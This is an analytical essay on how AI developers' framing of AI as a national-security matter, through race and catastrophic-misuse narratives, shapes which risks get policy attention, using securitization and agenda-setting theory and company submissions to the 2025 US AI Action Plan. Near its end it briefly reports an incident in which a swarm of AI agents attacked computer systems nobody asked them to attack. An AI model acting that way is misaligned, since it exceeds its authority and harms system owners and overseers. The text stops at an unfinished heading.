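# How security framing by AI developers shapes which risks get attention

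## What securitization and agenda-setting research say

AI companies sell their products to the public as help with writing, study and office work, but they also describe AI, especially to governments, as a matter of national security. Security framing means describing AI mainly as a question of national or international security, and it has two strands. Race framing presents AI as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. Catastrophic-misuse framing presents AI as dangerous because someone could use it for mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. The two often appear in the same speech, though they can support opposite policies. Fear of losing a race is a reason to build faster, while fear of a home-made pathogen is a reason to test first and perhaps hold a model back.

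How AI is described matters partly because the description helps determine who deals with it. The same model, such as one that answers questions in a phone app, can fall to different agencies. Described as a consumer product, it goes to the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices, which would ask whether it misleads or hurts its users. Described as a possible weapon, it goes to the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon, which would ask what an attacker could do with it. Described as a prize in a contest with China, it goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, which would ask who abroad might get hold of it.

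Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, tabulates what tends to go with such labels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of task. When people treat AGI as a product, regulators and the public scrutinize it, and its makers worry about liability and reputation. When they treat it as a strategic asset, it is kept under administrative secrecy and national command, and those in charge tolerate more risk. Max does not test this taxonomy, and its categories can overlap, since a company can sell the same model to schools and to an army. Still, the table illustrates well the concern that changing the label may change who is accountable to whom.

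Critics of security framing say that it draws attention and resources away from three classes of risk. Sub-existential misuse is harmful use of AI that does not threaten human survival, such as fraud, harassment, fake sexual images and ordinary cybercrime. Authoritarian drift is a gradual weakening of checks on power inside a country, here with the help of AI, for example through mass surveillance. Domestic harms are harms to people in a developer's own country from ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, job loss and harm to children. These classes can overlap. A police force that arrests the wrong man because of a face-recognition error has caused a domestic harm, and if it uses the same cameras on protesters, that is a step in authoritarian drift. In most of these cases the victim is a person rather than a state, and the culprit is often a fellow citizen, a local company or the government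 itself. Theory can give reasons to expect crowding out, where one risk loses attention, money or staff because of the focus on another, but whether it happens to these risks is an empirical question.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where much of the work began.

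Securitization starts with a securitizing actor, someone with enough standing that others listen, such as a minister, a general or the head of a large company. The actor claims that a referent object, something valued such as a state, a democracy or humanity, faces a threat to its existence. The claim is only a securitizing move until an audience accepts it. If the audience does, the authorities gain room for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or bypassing the usual procedures.

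In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. In securitization terms, the commission is the actor, Congress is the audience and the programme is the extraordinary measure. The recommendation remains a securitizing move unless Congress accepts the case for the programme.

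Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compares saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where speaking is itself an act. A person in the right position who says the word claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, so a securitization can succeed whether or not the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), point out that calling an issue securitized means only that people were persuaded by its portrayal as a security threat. The term therefore does not imply that the danger is exaggerated. An AI-designed pandemic, for example, could be both a grave threat and a successful securitization.

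Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object is humanity rather than a single state. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Buzan and Wæver, in later work that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, gave a reason to expect such claims to lose out to national ones: a state has a definite rival, which strengthens its sense of identity, and humanity has none. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation, blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of past attempts to securitize threats to humanity.

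National and global security do not always conflict, though. A government that tightens screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences because it fears an attack at home also makes its neighbours safer. A rule that American laboratories must guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft would also help to keep those weights from terrorists. But a state that wants AI chiefly for a military lead has reasons to spend more, take less care and refuse agreements. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on the referent object than on how speakers describe the threat and which measures follow. That is a reason to keep the two strands of security framing apart, since states can share a fear of catastrophic misuse but are threats to each other in a race.

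*'Securitization' revisited*, a review article, describes another group of scholars, sometimes called the Paris School, who study speeches less than offices, databases and forms. Didier Bigo found that police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and others he called insecurity professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading. All of these were then treated as security issues without anyone needing to declare an emergency, and this displaced other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of social inequality. Tugba Basaran similarly found that governments had used quite ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, which look like exceptional measures.

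On the Paris view, a researcher who wanted to know whether AI had become a security matter would learn less from chief executives' speeches than from finding out who staffs a government testing office, where those people worked before, and what their standard tests measure. A test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons might begin as a response to one alarming claim and continue as routine for years after the claim had dropped out of the news.

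### The case for ordinary politics, and a weak point in the theory

Wæver argued that more security is not always better, and his formula was "less security, more politics". He had in mind Cold War Europe, where communist governments could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival and then use any means against it. Western politicians who wanted détente, an easing of tension, tried to remove this excuse by reassuring those governments. They hoped some disputes could then be treated as matters for bargaining instead of survival. In Wæver's account, "security" is an instrument of those already in power, who can easily use it for their own ends.

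Wæver applied the same reasoning to the environment, which activists and ministers had begun to call a security issue because the label mobilizes people. He agreed that it does, but argued that it also brings military habits of thought, with a threat, a defence and the state as defender. He cited Richard Moss's warning that centralized state responses suit organized violence far better than pollution. Security threats are also traditionally seen as coming from abroad, so the label tends to direct attention away from a country's own part in the problem. On immigration, he cited Elizabeth Ferris's observation that notions of security threat were crowding out humanitarian and economic perspectives.

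Wæver's argument about the environment, when applied to AI, anticipates much of the complaint about domestic harms. A legislator who thinks the danger of AI comes from China or terrorists has less reason to look at what an American chatbot does to American teenagers. But this is reasoning by analogy, and Wæver gave illustrations, not measurements. A legislator may also worry about both kinds of danger.

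Buzan and his colleagues described returning an issue to normal bargaining as the preferred "long-range option", a phrase that Hansen (2012) takes up in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. Jef Huysmans had objected that this preference was managerial and technical, with no real ethical or political content. Hansen answers that choosing whether to treat something as security or as politics is itself political, and that whoever makes the choice is responsible for it. She also describes how the return to normal bargaining can go wrong through what she calls silencing. Her example, from Megan MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone, is that female former fighters missed out on the funding and attention that male former fighters received. Removing the security label does not by itself ensure that people are heard, and sometimes they need the label to get funding.

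The criticism most relevant to AI is about the audience. The 1998 book defined securitization as successful only when an audience accepts it, but left unclear who the audience was and how an observer could recognize acceptance. Michael Williams called the concept "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver himself conceded that it needed a better definition. Without a way to recognize acceptance, a researcher can find securitization wherever officials talk about threats.

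Later scholars replied by distinguishing between kinds of audience. *'Securitization' revisited* recounts Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but he obtained a formal mandate from Parliament, which was enough for him to act. On this view, the audience that matters is the enabling audience, whose consent gives the actor power. A company that warns of Chinese AI might fail to persuade voters but still persuade a Senate committee or a procurement office. Opinion polls are then a poor test of whether security framing has changed policy, as new laws are of whether it has changed minds. It remains unclear how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has established how much change is enough.

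### How issues compete for attention

Agenda-setting research starts from the fact that the press, the public and officials can attend to only a few problems at a time. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems get that attention.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared the issues that uncommitted voters in one community ranked as most important during the 1968 American presidential campaign with the issues that those voters' news media covered most. The two rankings matched closely. They argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and its position. For AI, this implies that a run of front-page stories about China could raise rivalry on the public's list of worries relative to, say, voice-cloning fraud, even among readers who disagree with the stories,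 because the claim concerns which issues people think about and not what they conclude.

A single comparison in one town cannot show whether the press leads the public or follows it. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) describes "considerable confusion" in the decade after the first study, with researchers divided over the direction of cause and even over whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. It used experiments to address the problem. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field also widened its focus from the prominence of whole issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brings the work close to the study of framing. This wider focus suits AI because the topic may be high on the agenda whatever anyone says, and the dispute is over which aspects of it people see.

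*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Its example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgement and American support for the other side was the remedy. The framing of AI development as a race with China has the same four parts. The problem is that the American lead is shrinking, the cause is the Chinese state, the judgement is that its system is oppressive, and the remedy is to build faster and restrict exports.

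A frame also works by omission. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. Entman sees a political equivalent in the debate before the Gulf War of 1991. American news coverage debated whether to go to war at once or impose sanctions, with war likely later, but barely covered negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A lively debate about AI could be just as narrow. Two senators could argue hard over whether export controls or more data centres will keep America ahead, without either mentioning consumer protection.

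Entman cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because salience depends on the reader as well as the text. This applies to most research on how people talk about AI. For example, counting security language in company statements measures what the companies said, but not whether it influenced their audience.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a classic work on American government, distinguished three streams that run more or less separately: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists keep ready, and the political mood, which changes with elections and campaigns. A policy window opens briefly when the streams meet, often after a crisis or a change of government. People with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then attach it to whatever problem opened the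 window. In AI policy, a large cyberattack or a striking Chinese model would probably favour whoever had already drafted a bill. That will often be a security specialist, but an advocate for children could also add a clause to a security bill, and the security scare would then help a neglected risk get attention. *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert have proposed combining Kingdon's streams with securitization theory to help show how different audiences affect one another as a policy is made.

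Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy stays the same for years and then changes abruptly. Congress and the president cannot follow every subject, so they leave most of them to small communities of specialists, who do well as long as the subject keeps a favourable public image. Change comes when opponents alter that image and find another policy venue (a body that will handle the issue), such as a court, a consumer regulator or a different legislative committee. Civil nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s it was associated with progress and had sympathetic overseers in the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress. As critics shifted the discussion to safety, other committees, the courts and the states took an interest, and the industry lost control of the issue.

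Image and venue thus reinforce each other. If lawmakers come to see AI as a strategic asset, they have a reason to hand it to defence and intelligence bodies, where parents' groups, trade unions and civil-rights lawyers have little standing, and those bodies will then describe it in their own terms. Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that such a move would be sudden. Nuclear power moved in the opposite direction, from a closed security setting into open ones, and the theory does not rule out AI doing the same.

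### Threat, risk and regulation in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, used the Copenhagen vocabulary to analyze American writing about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and the press (mainly CNN and *The New York Times*). They applied thirty codes to passages and counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

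The scheme used to sort the texts comes from research on climate policy. Threat-based securitization describes a direct danger to the existence of something valued, usually with a named enemy, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based securitization describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, the issue is governable like any other, and people trade it off against other goods. Only two of the 25 texts fell mainly under normal politics, one of them a 2024 State Department statement.

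The counts below come from their tables. Each figure in the first three rows is the number of times the two codes occurred together.

| Code | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| All uses of the column's code | 1,135 | 383 | not given | 255 |

"Regulation" occurs with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. Part of the gap between "risk" and "threat" arises because "risk" was coded about three times as often. Regulation accompanies roughly 6 in every 100 uses of "risk", 2 in every 100 of "threat" and 1 in 255 of "adversary". Adjusting for frequency therefore shrinks the difference between "risk" and "threat" from ninefold to about threefold, while the difference between "risk" and "adversary" remains large.

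In the "catastrophic" column, talk of catastrophe occurs with regulation 19 times and never with militarization, while talk of adversaries occurs with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. If this pattern held more widely, critics would be wrong to blame "security talk" in general for the neglect of regulation, because only the talk of adversaries would tend to leave regulation out.

Individual documents differ just as sharply. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, "regulation" makes up 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president, "regulation" makes up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent, and there are 696 references to China. Most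 of the scientific statements take humanity as the referent object. The exceptions include *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States stands for a free world under threat from rivals such as China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore argue for the language of risk, which they think is easier to combine with ordinary law and international agreement, though they admit that it can spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity. They also observe that much AI regulation needs no security argument. For example, the 2023 order required developers of very large models to report on training and test results, and drug makers and airlines have similar duties. They think a security argument would probably be needed for a system in which the government registered and controlled every model above some level of ability.

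The study suggests that writers who discuss adversaries seldom discuss regulation alongside them, but it cannot show that the first habit causes the second. It attributes much of the difference to the institutions behind the texts. A national security commission's job is to write about rivals, and an executive order that sets rules for companies will naturally use regulatory language. The study also raises the possibility that the party in power matters, since the threat-based documents came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but it calls the evidence for this inconclusive. Twenty-five texts are too few to separate these explanations, and a few long reports can dominate the totals.

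The choice of texts is also a problem. For the government reports, the authors searched for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. That search could easily have missed a memo on chatbots and consumer fraud written in plain regulatory language, so the small number of texts under normal politics is weak evidence of how officials usually write. The coding is also partly circular, because the authors used references to traditional regulation as one of the signs of the language of risk. They report no check of whether a second coder would have sorted the passages the same way.

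The study also does not trace any text to a later law, budget or test. Showing that the language caused such outcomes would require that step and a comparison, such as between the same agency before and after it changed its language, or between two similar AI risks of which only one was labeled a security issue.

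## How AI developers have described AI as a security matter

Government bodies, scientists and journalists wrote most of the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. The companies that build AI have made their own case to Congress, the White House and the public since at least 2017. Many describe AI as a contest with China, but they draw different conclusions, and some have asked the government for opposite things.

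The most detailed chronology is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, an online publication about AI. It rests largely on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Hashim edits Transformer, so the article and the paper are not independent. The four argue that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They say this has crowded out other policies and made it harder for the United States and China to cooperate.

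Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking about China. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses all of these ties. Readers can check most of the article's quotations, but Transformer chose them to support a thesis, and a history of what companies said about China leaves out what they said about other subjects.

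### Early appeals to the rivalry

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence took notice. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told U.S. intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

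In 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The senators had called him in about a domestic harm, but part of his answer was about foreign competition. He warned of a strategic and competitive threat from Chinese technology companies, and argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under other rules. This was an ordinary argument about competitiveness. He did not claim that China threatened the country's existence, so in the Copenhagen School's terms it was hardly a securitizing move.

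In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited China as a reason for the government to spend more and restrict trade, whereas Zuckerberg had cited it as a reason for the government to hold back. The commission was a public body, but people from the industry did much to set its direction. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other technology executives sat on it. The commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Its recommendations included more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

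Executives at companies that sold to the military also described AI as a competition between countries. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI and that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare would win. Both companies won defence contracts during this period.

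### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Congress began to consider what to do about AI, and a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on it in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed recordings of the hearings, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and grouped passages by theme. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI promises enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable, and that they repeatedly expressed a set of beliefs she calls AI nationalism. She also found that senators took up all three ideas.

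Leach uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators to balance concerns about national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Leach argues that this rhetoric leaves less room for criticism because it makes limits on the companies look un-American.

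Leach's category is wider than race framing. Gupta objected to a style of regulation, and he also said that "something needs to be done". Christina Montgomery of IBM, another of Leach's examples, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI to avoid hindering innovation. Companies make that argument in most industries, and it does not depend on foreign competition.

Leach also gives representative quotations but no counts, so her study does not show how much of the testimony was AI nationalism. She writes that senators took the idea up after industry witnesses laid it out, but she does not show that any senator changed his or her mind, and members of Congress in 2023 could have heard about China from many other sources. Her figures for the witnesses are inconsistent. In the text, ten of sixteen participants come from the industry, while the appendix lists 21 people, eight of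 whom she classes simply as technology industry and five more of whom had present or past ties to it. On either count the industry was well represented. Yet two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, so the talk of American leadership did not keep those subjects off this subcommittee's agenda.

### From the "entente" to the "AI War"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies win the AI race through an "entente" strategy, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would expand its AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to the chips they need. Authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy and share in the economic benefits of AI, or face a coalition whose military had better AI than theirs. Amodei presented democracy, rather than the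 United States alone, as the thing to be protected, but his practical advice, to build fast and keep chips from China, was much the same as that of people who spoke only of American power.

Scale AI used blunter language in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter from Wang with a five-point plan. The public could read the advertisement, but it was addressed to Trump, who could act on the plan without persuading anyone else. He was close to what securitization scholars call an enabling audience.

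That same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled several American ones and that anyone could download. Companies and officials took the release as support for policies they already favoured. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held back American companies. Amodei concluded that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", according to ChinaTalk, an interview series on China and technology.

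### Three answers to one request

Trump had also ordered his officials to draw up an AI Action Plan, and in February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas. NITRD, the federal office that published the responses, lists 10,068 of them. The plan's stated purpose was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and to remove burdens on private companies, so every respondent had a reason to write about dominance and burdens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered within a week of one another, which makes it easier to see what each company chose to add.

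OpenAI (2025) added references to China, with 36 in 15 pages: 19 to the PRC, 12 to the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), and only five using the words "China" or "Chinese". Transformer's figure of more than 30 mentions is right if the abbreviations are counted. Anthropic (2025) mentions China six times in ten pages and refers to adversaries eight times, usually without naming them. Google (2025) mentions China twice in 12 pages, both times in a passage about patents.

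| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 March 2025 | 13 March 2025 | 6 March 2025 |
| References to China | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| What China is a reason for | Overriding state laws, use of copyrighted data, data centres, export rules, government use of AI | Easier challenges to faulty patents | Government testing of models, tighter chip exports |
| State laws on frontier models | Override them | Override them | No request |
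| Chip exports | Keep controls on China, ease them for friendly countries | "Balanced" controls, less burden on U.S. cloud companies | Tighten |
| Other risks named | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, espionage, back doors in foreign models | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, privacy, undisclosed AI-generated content | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models, economic disruption |

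OpenAI tied each of its five proposals to the rivalry with China, including some with little obvious connection to security. Copyright is the clearest example. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, and argue that the American doctrine of fair use allows this. OpenAI reasoned that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted material whatever the law said, that American developers would fall behind if they could not, and that the race would then be "effectively over". It called fair use a matter of national security. It also counted 781 AI bills in the states and listed the burden of such laws among China's strategic advantages, since states can enforce their rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be protected from state rules on the security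 of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

Google asked for much the same things as OpenAI. It wanted copyright exceptions because they had helped science and innovation, and it wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models because a patchwork would slow development. Google did write of a "global AI competition" and a lead that was not assured, but it did not cite a Chinese threat or mention the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests that OpenAI's requests did not depend on its race framing. OpenAI may have expected the framing to make them more persuasive, but there is no way to tell from the two documents whether it did. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* also contrasted OpenAI's geopolitical approach with Google's market-driven one at the time.

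The wording of one document is a poor guide to a company's general position. Google was less reticent in a separate post on national security, published early in the same administration, where it called for trade and export policies that would help American firms "outcompete China and its national champions".

Anthropic cited China mainly to argue for two kinds of government action. One was giving federal agencies the ability to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for dangerous abilities. As evidence, Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic thus based its case for testing on catastrophic misuse as well as on the rivalry with China. It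 added that the government should require tests of companies like itself if the evidence showed critical risks.

Anthropic also asked for stricter limits on chip exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced American chips. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could order without a review, to control exports of the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement. OpenAI supported the tiers but wanted more countries in the top tier, with no caps on the computing power they could buy. Google complained that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies.

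Anthropic also used security arguments for policies in which it had a plain commercial interest. It wanted faster permits for power lines and data centres, and a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027. It warned that American developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries offering cheap energy. OpenAI went a little further and suggested a national security waiver from environmental review. Such a waiver is a small but exact example of what the Copenhagen School calls an extraordinary measure.

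### The risks that the three companies left out

All three companies named cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They said little about other harms, and what they covered varied. Anthropic asked the government to collect data on how AI was changing work and to consider how it might affect tax revenue. Google discussed worker training and supported labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. It also asked the government to keep its existing limits on federal uses of AI that could seriously affect people, and argued that developers should not be responsible for their customers' misuse.

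OpenAI mentioned identity fraud only to say that DeepSeek's models were more willing than other models to explain it. One of its democratic principles was preventing governments from using AI to "amass power and control their citizens," but it proposed no such limit on the American government, which it urged to adopt AI faster. None of the companies discussed discrimination or harm to children.

The White House's request seems to explain these gaps more simply than the race with China does. The White House had asked how to extend American dominance and reduce the burden on companies, and a company answering that question has little reason to volunteer the harms its products may do. Google barely mentioned China, yet it also left out discrimination and children. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of jingoism, but he also complained that Anthropic had pushed existential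 risk aside. Anthropic came closest to that subject when it asked for a study of the security needed to keep control of highly autonomous models.

Google wrote that AI policymaking had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and it welcomed signs that the new administration was changing this. On that view, the rivalry would correct an existing imbalance.

Anthropic broadly approved of the finished plan, which came out in July 2025. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company said that many of the recommendations reflected its own, and it again called for strict export controls and transparency standards. In October, OpenAI told the White House it was pleased that the plan recognized AI's importance to the national interest. Companies that had asked for different things each found something to praise, so their approval is weak evidence of who influenced the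 plan.

### Opposite policies from the same rivalry

Companies disagree most over whether to sell chips to China. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted stricter controls. Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

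Transformer traces this disagreement to different ideas of what counts as winning the race, though both sides can say they are trying to beat China. People who think AGI will arrive soon and give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage have good reason to deny China the chips. Those who doubt AGI is close tend to define victory as market share, so they want as many countries as possible to use American hardware and software.

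Other companies and investors have used the US rivalry with China mainly to argue for fewer rules. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. A group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about America's competitive edge, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. His argument resembled OpenAI's, and some of the same people used it in campaigns against particular bills.

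Anthropic hardened its position on China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. That December, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Chhabra had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, but he thought the administration had acted too slowly. In May 2026 the company published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, which argued that democracies already had a large lead in computing power and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

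By then, executives and legislators both saw China as a rival and a threat. Munis (2026) reported in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that China came up in nearly every session of a conference in March. Keith Rabois of Khosla Ventures spoke of an "existential AI race". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called AI "an American birthright" and blamed alarm about mass unemployment on the laboratories' unhealthy obsession with AGI. But the conference was divided over how to respond to China, including over Nvidia, which had recently won approval from the American and Chinese governments to sell advanced chips there. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asked the executives to accept "some minor constraints" and keep American technology at home.

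These positions fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, Anthropic competes with Chinese model makers, and OpenAI needs data and would rather not follow separate rules in fifty states. The arguments may still be sincere, and Anthropic presumably lost some sales by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. But because of these interests, a company's statements about China are poor evidence of how dangerous China is.

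### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's systems and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The danger Amodei had in mind was AI acting on its own. This falls outside both strands of security framing, since neither reason concerns China or is mainly about criminals or terrorists misusing a model.

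Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought a coordinated slowdown could buy time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry objected to the essay.

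*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. More than 1,100 people at AI laboratories signed an open letter on pacing, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it.

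In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. He still supported keeping chips from the democracies' rivals, as he had in 2024, but instead of urging the democracies to scale up quickly, he now asked them to slow down as far as they could without losing their lead.

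## The case that AI is a national security matter and should be described as one

Defenders of describing AI as a national security matter say the description is accurate. Executives have commercial reasons to say so, but people with no models to sell make much the same argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027. In this scenario, fifty million people have just appeared somewhere in the world, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. The adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile, whether terrorists could hire them, and whether a dictator already controlled them. Amodei thinks a competent official would call this perhaps the gravest national security threat in a century. He expects AI to be equivalent to such a population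 within a few years, so he thinks the same description applies to AI.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The most capable models give whoever controls them a real advantage in war and in cyberattacks.
2. A hostile or authoritarian state could use that advantage to coerce others.
3. Governments act faster on security than on most other matters.
4. An accurate description of AI as a security matter therefore directs attention to where the stakes are highest.

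The conclusion also depends on the largest harms AI could do being security harms, which its defenders seldom state. They argue at length for the military advantage and the danger of coercion, but mostly take their assumptions about how fast governments act for granted.

### Why a lead might be decisive

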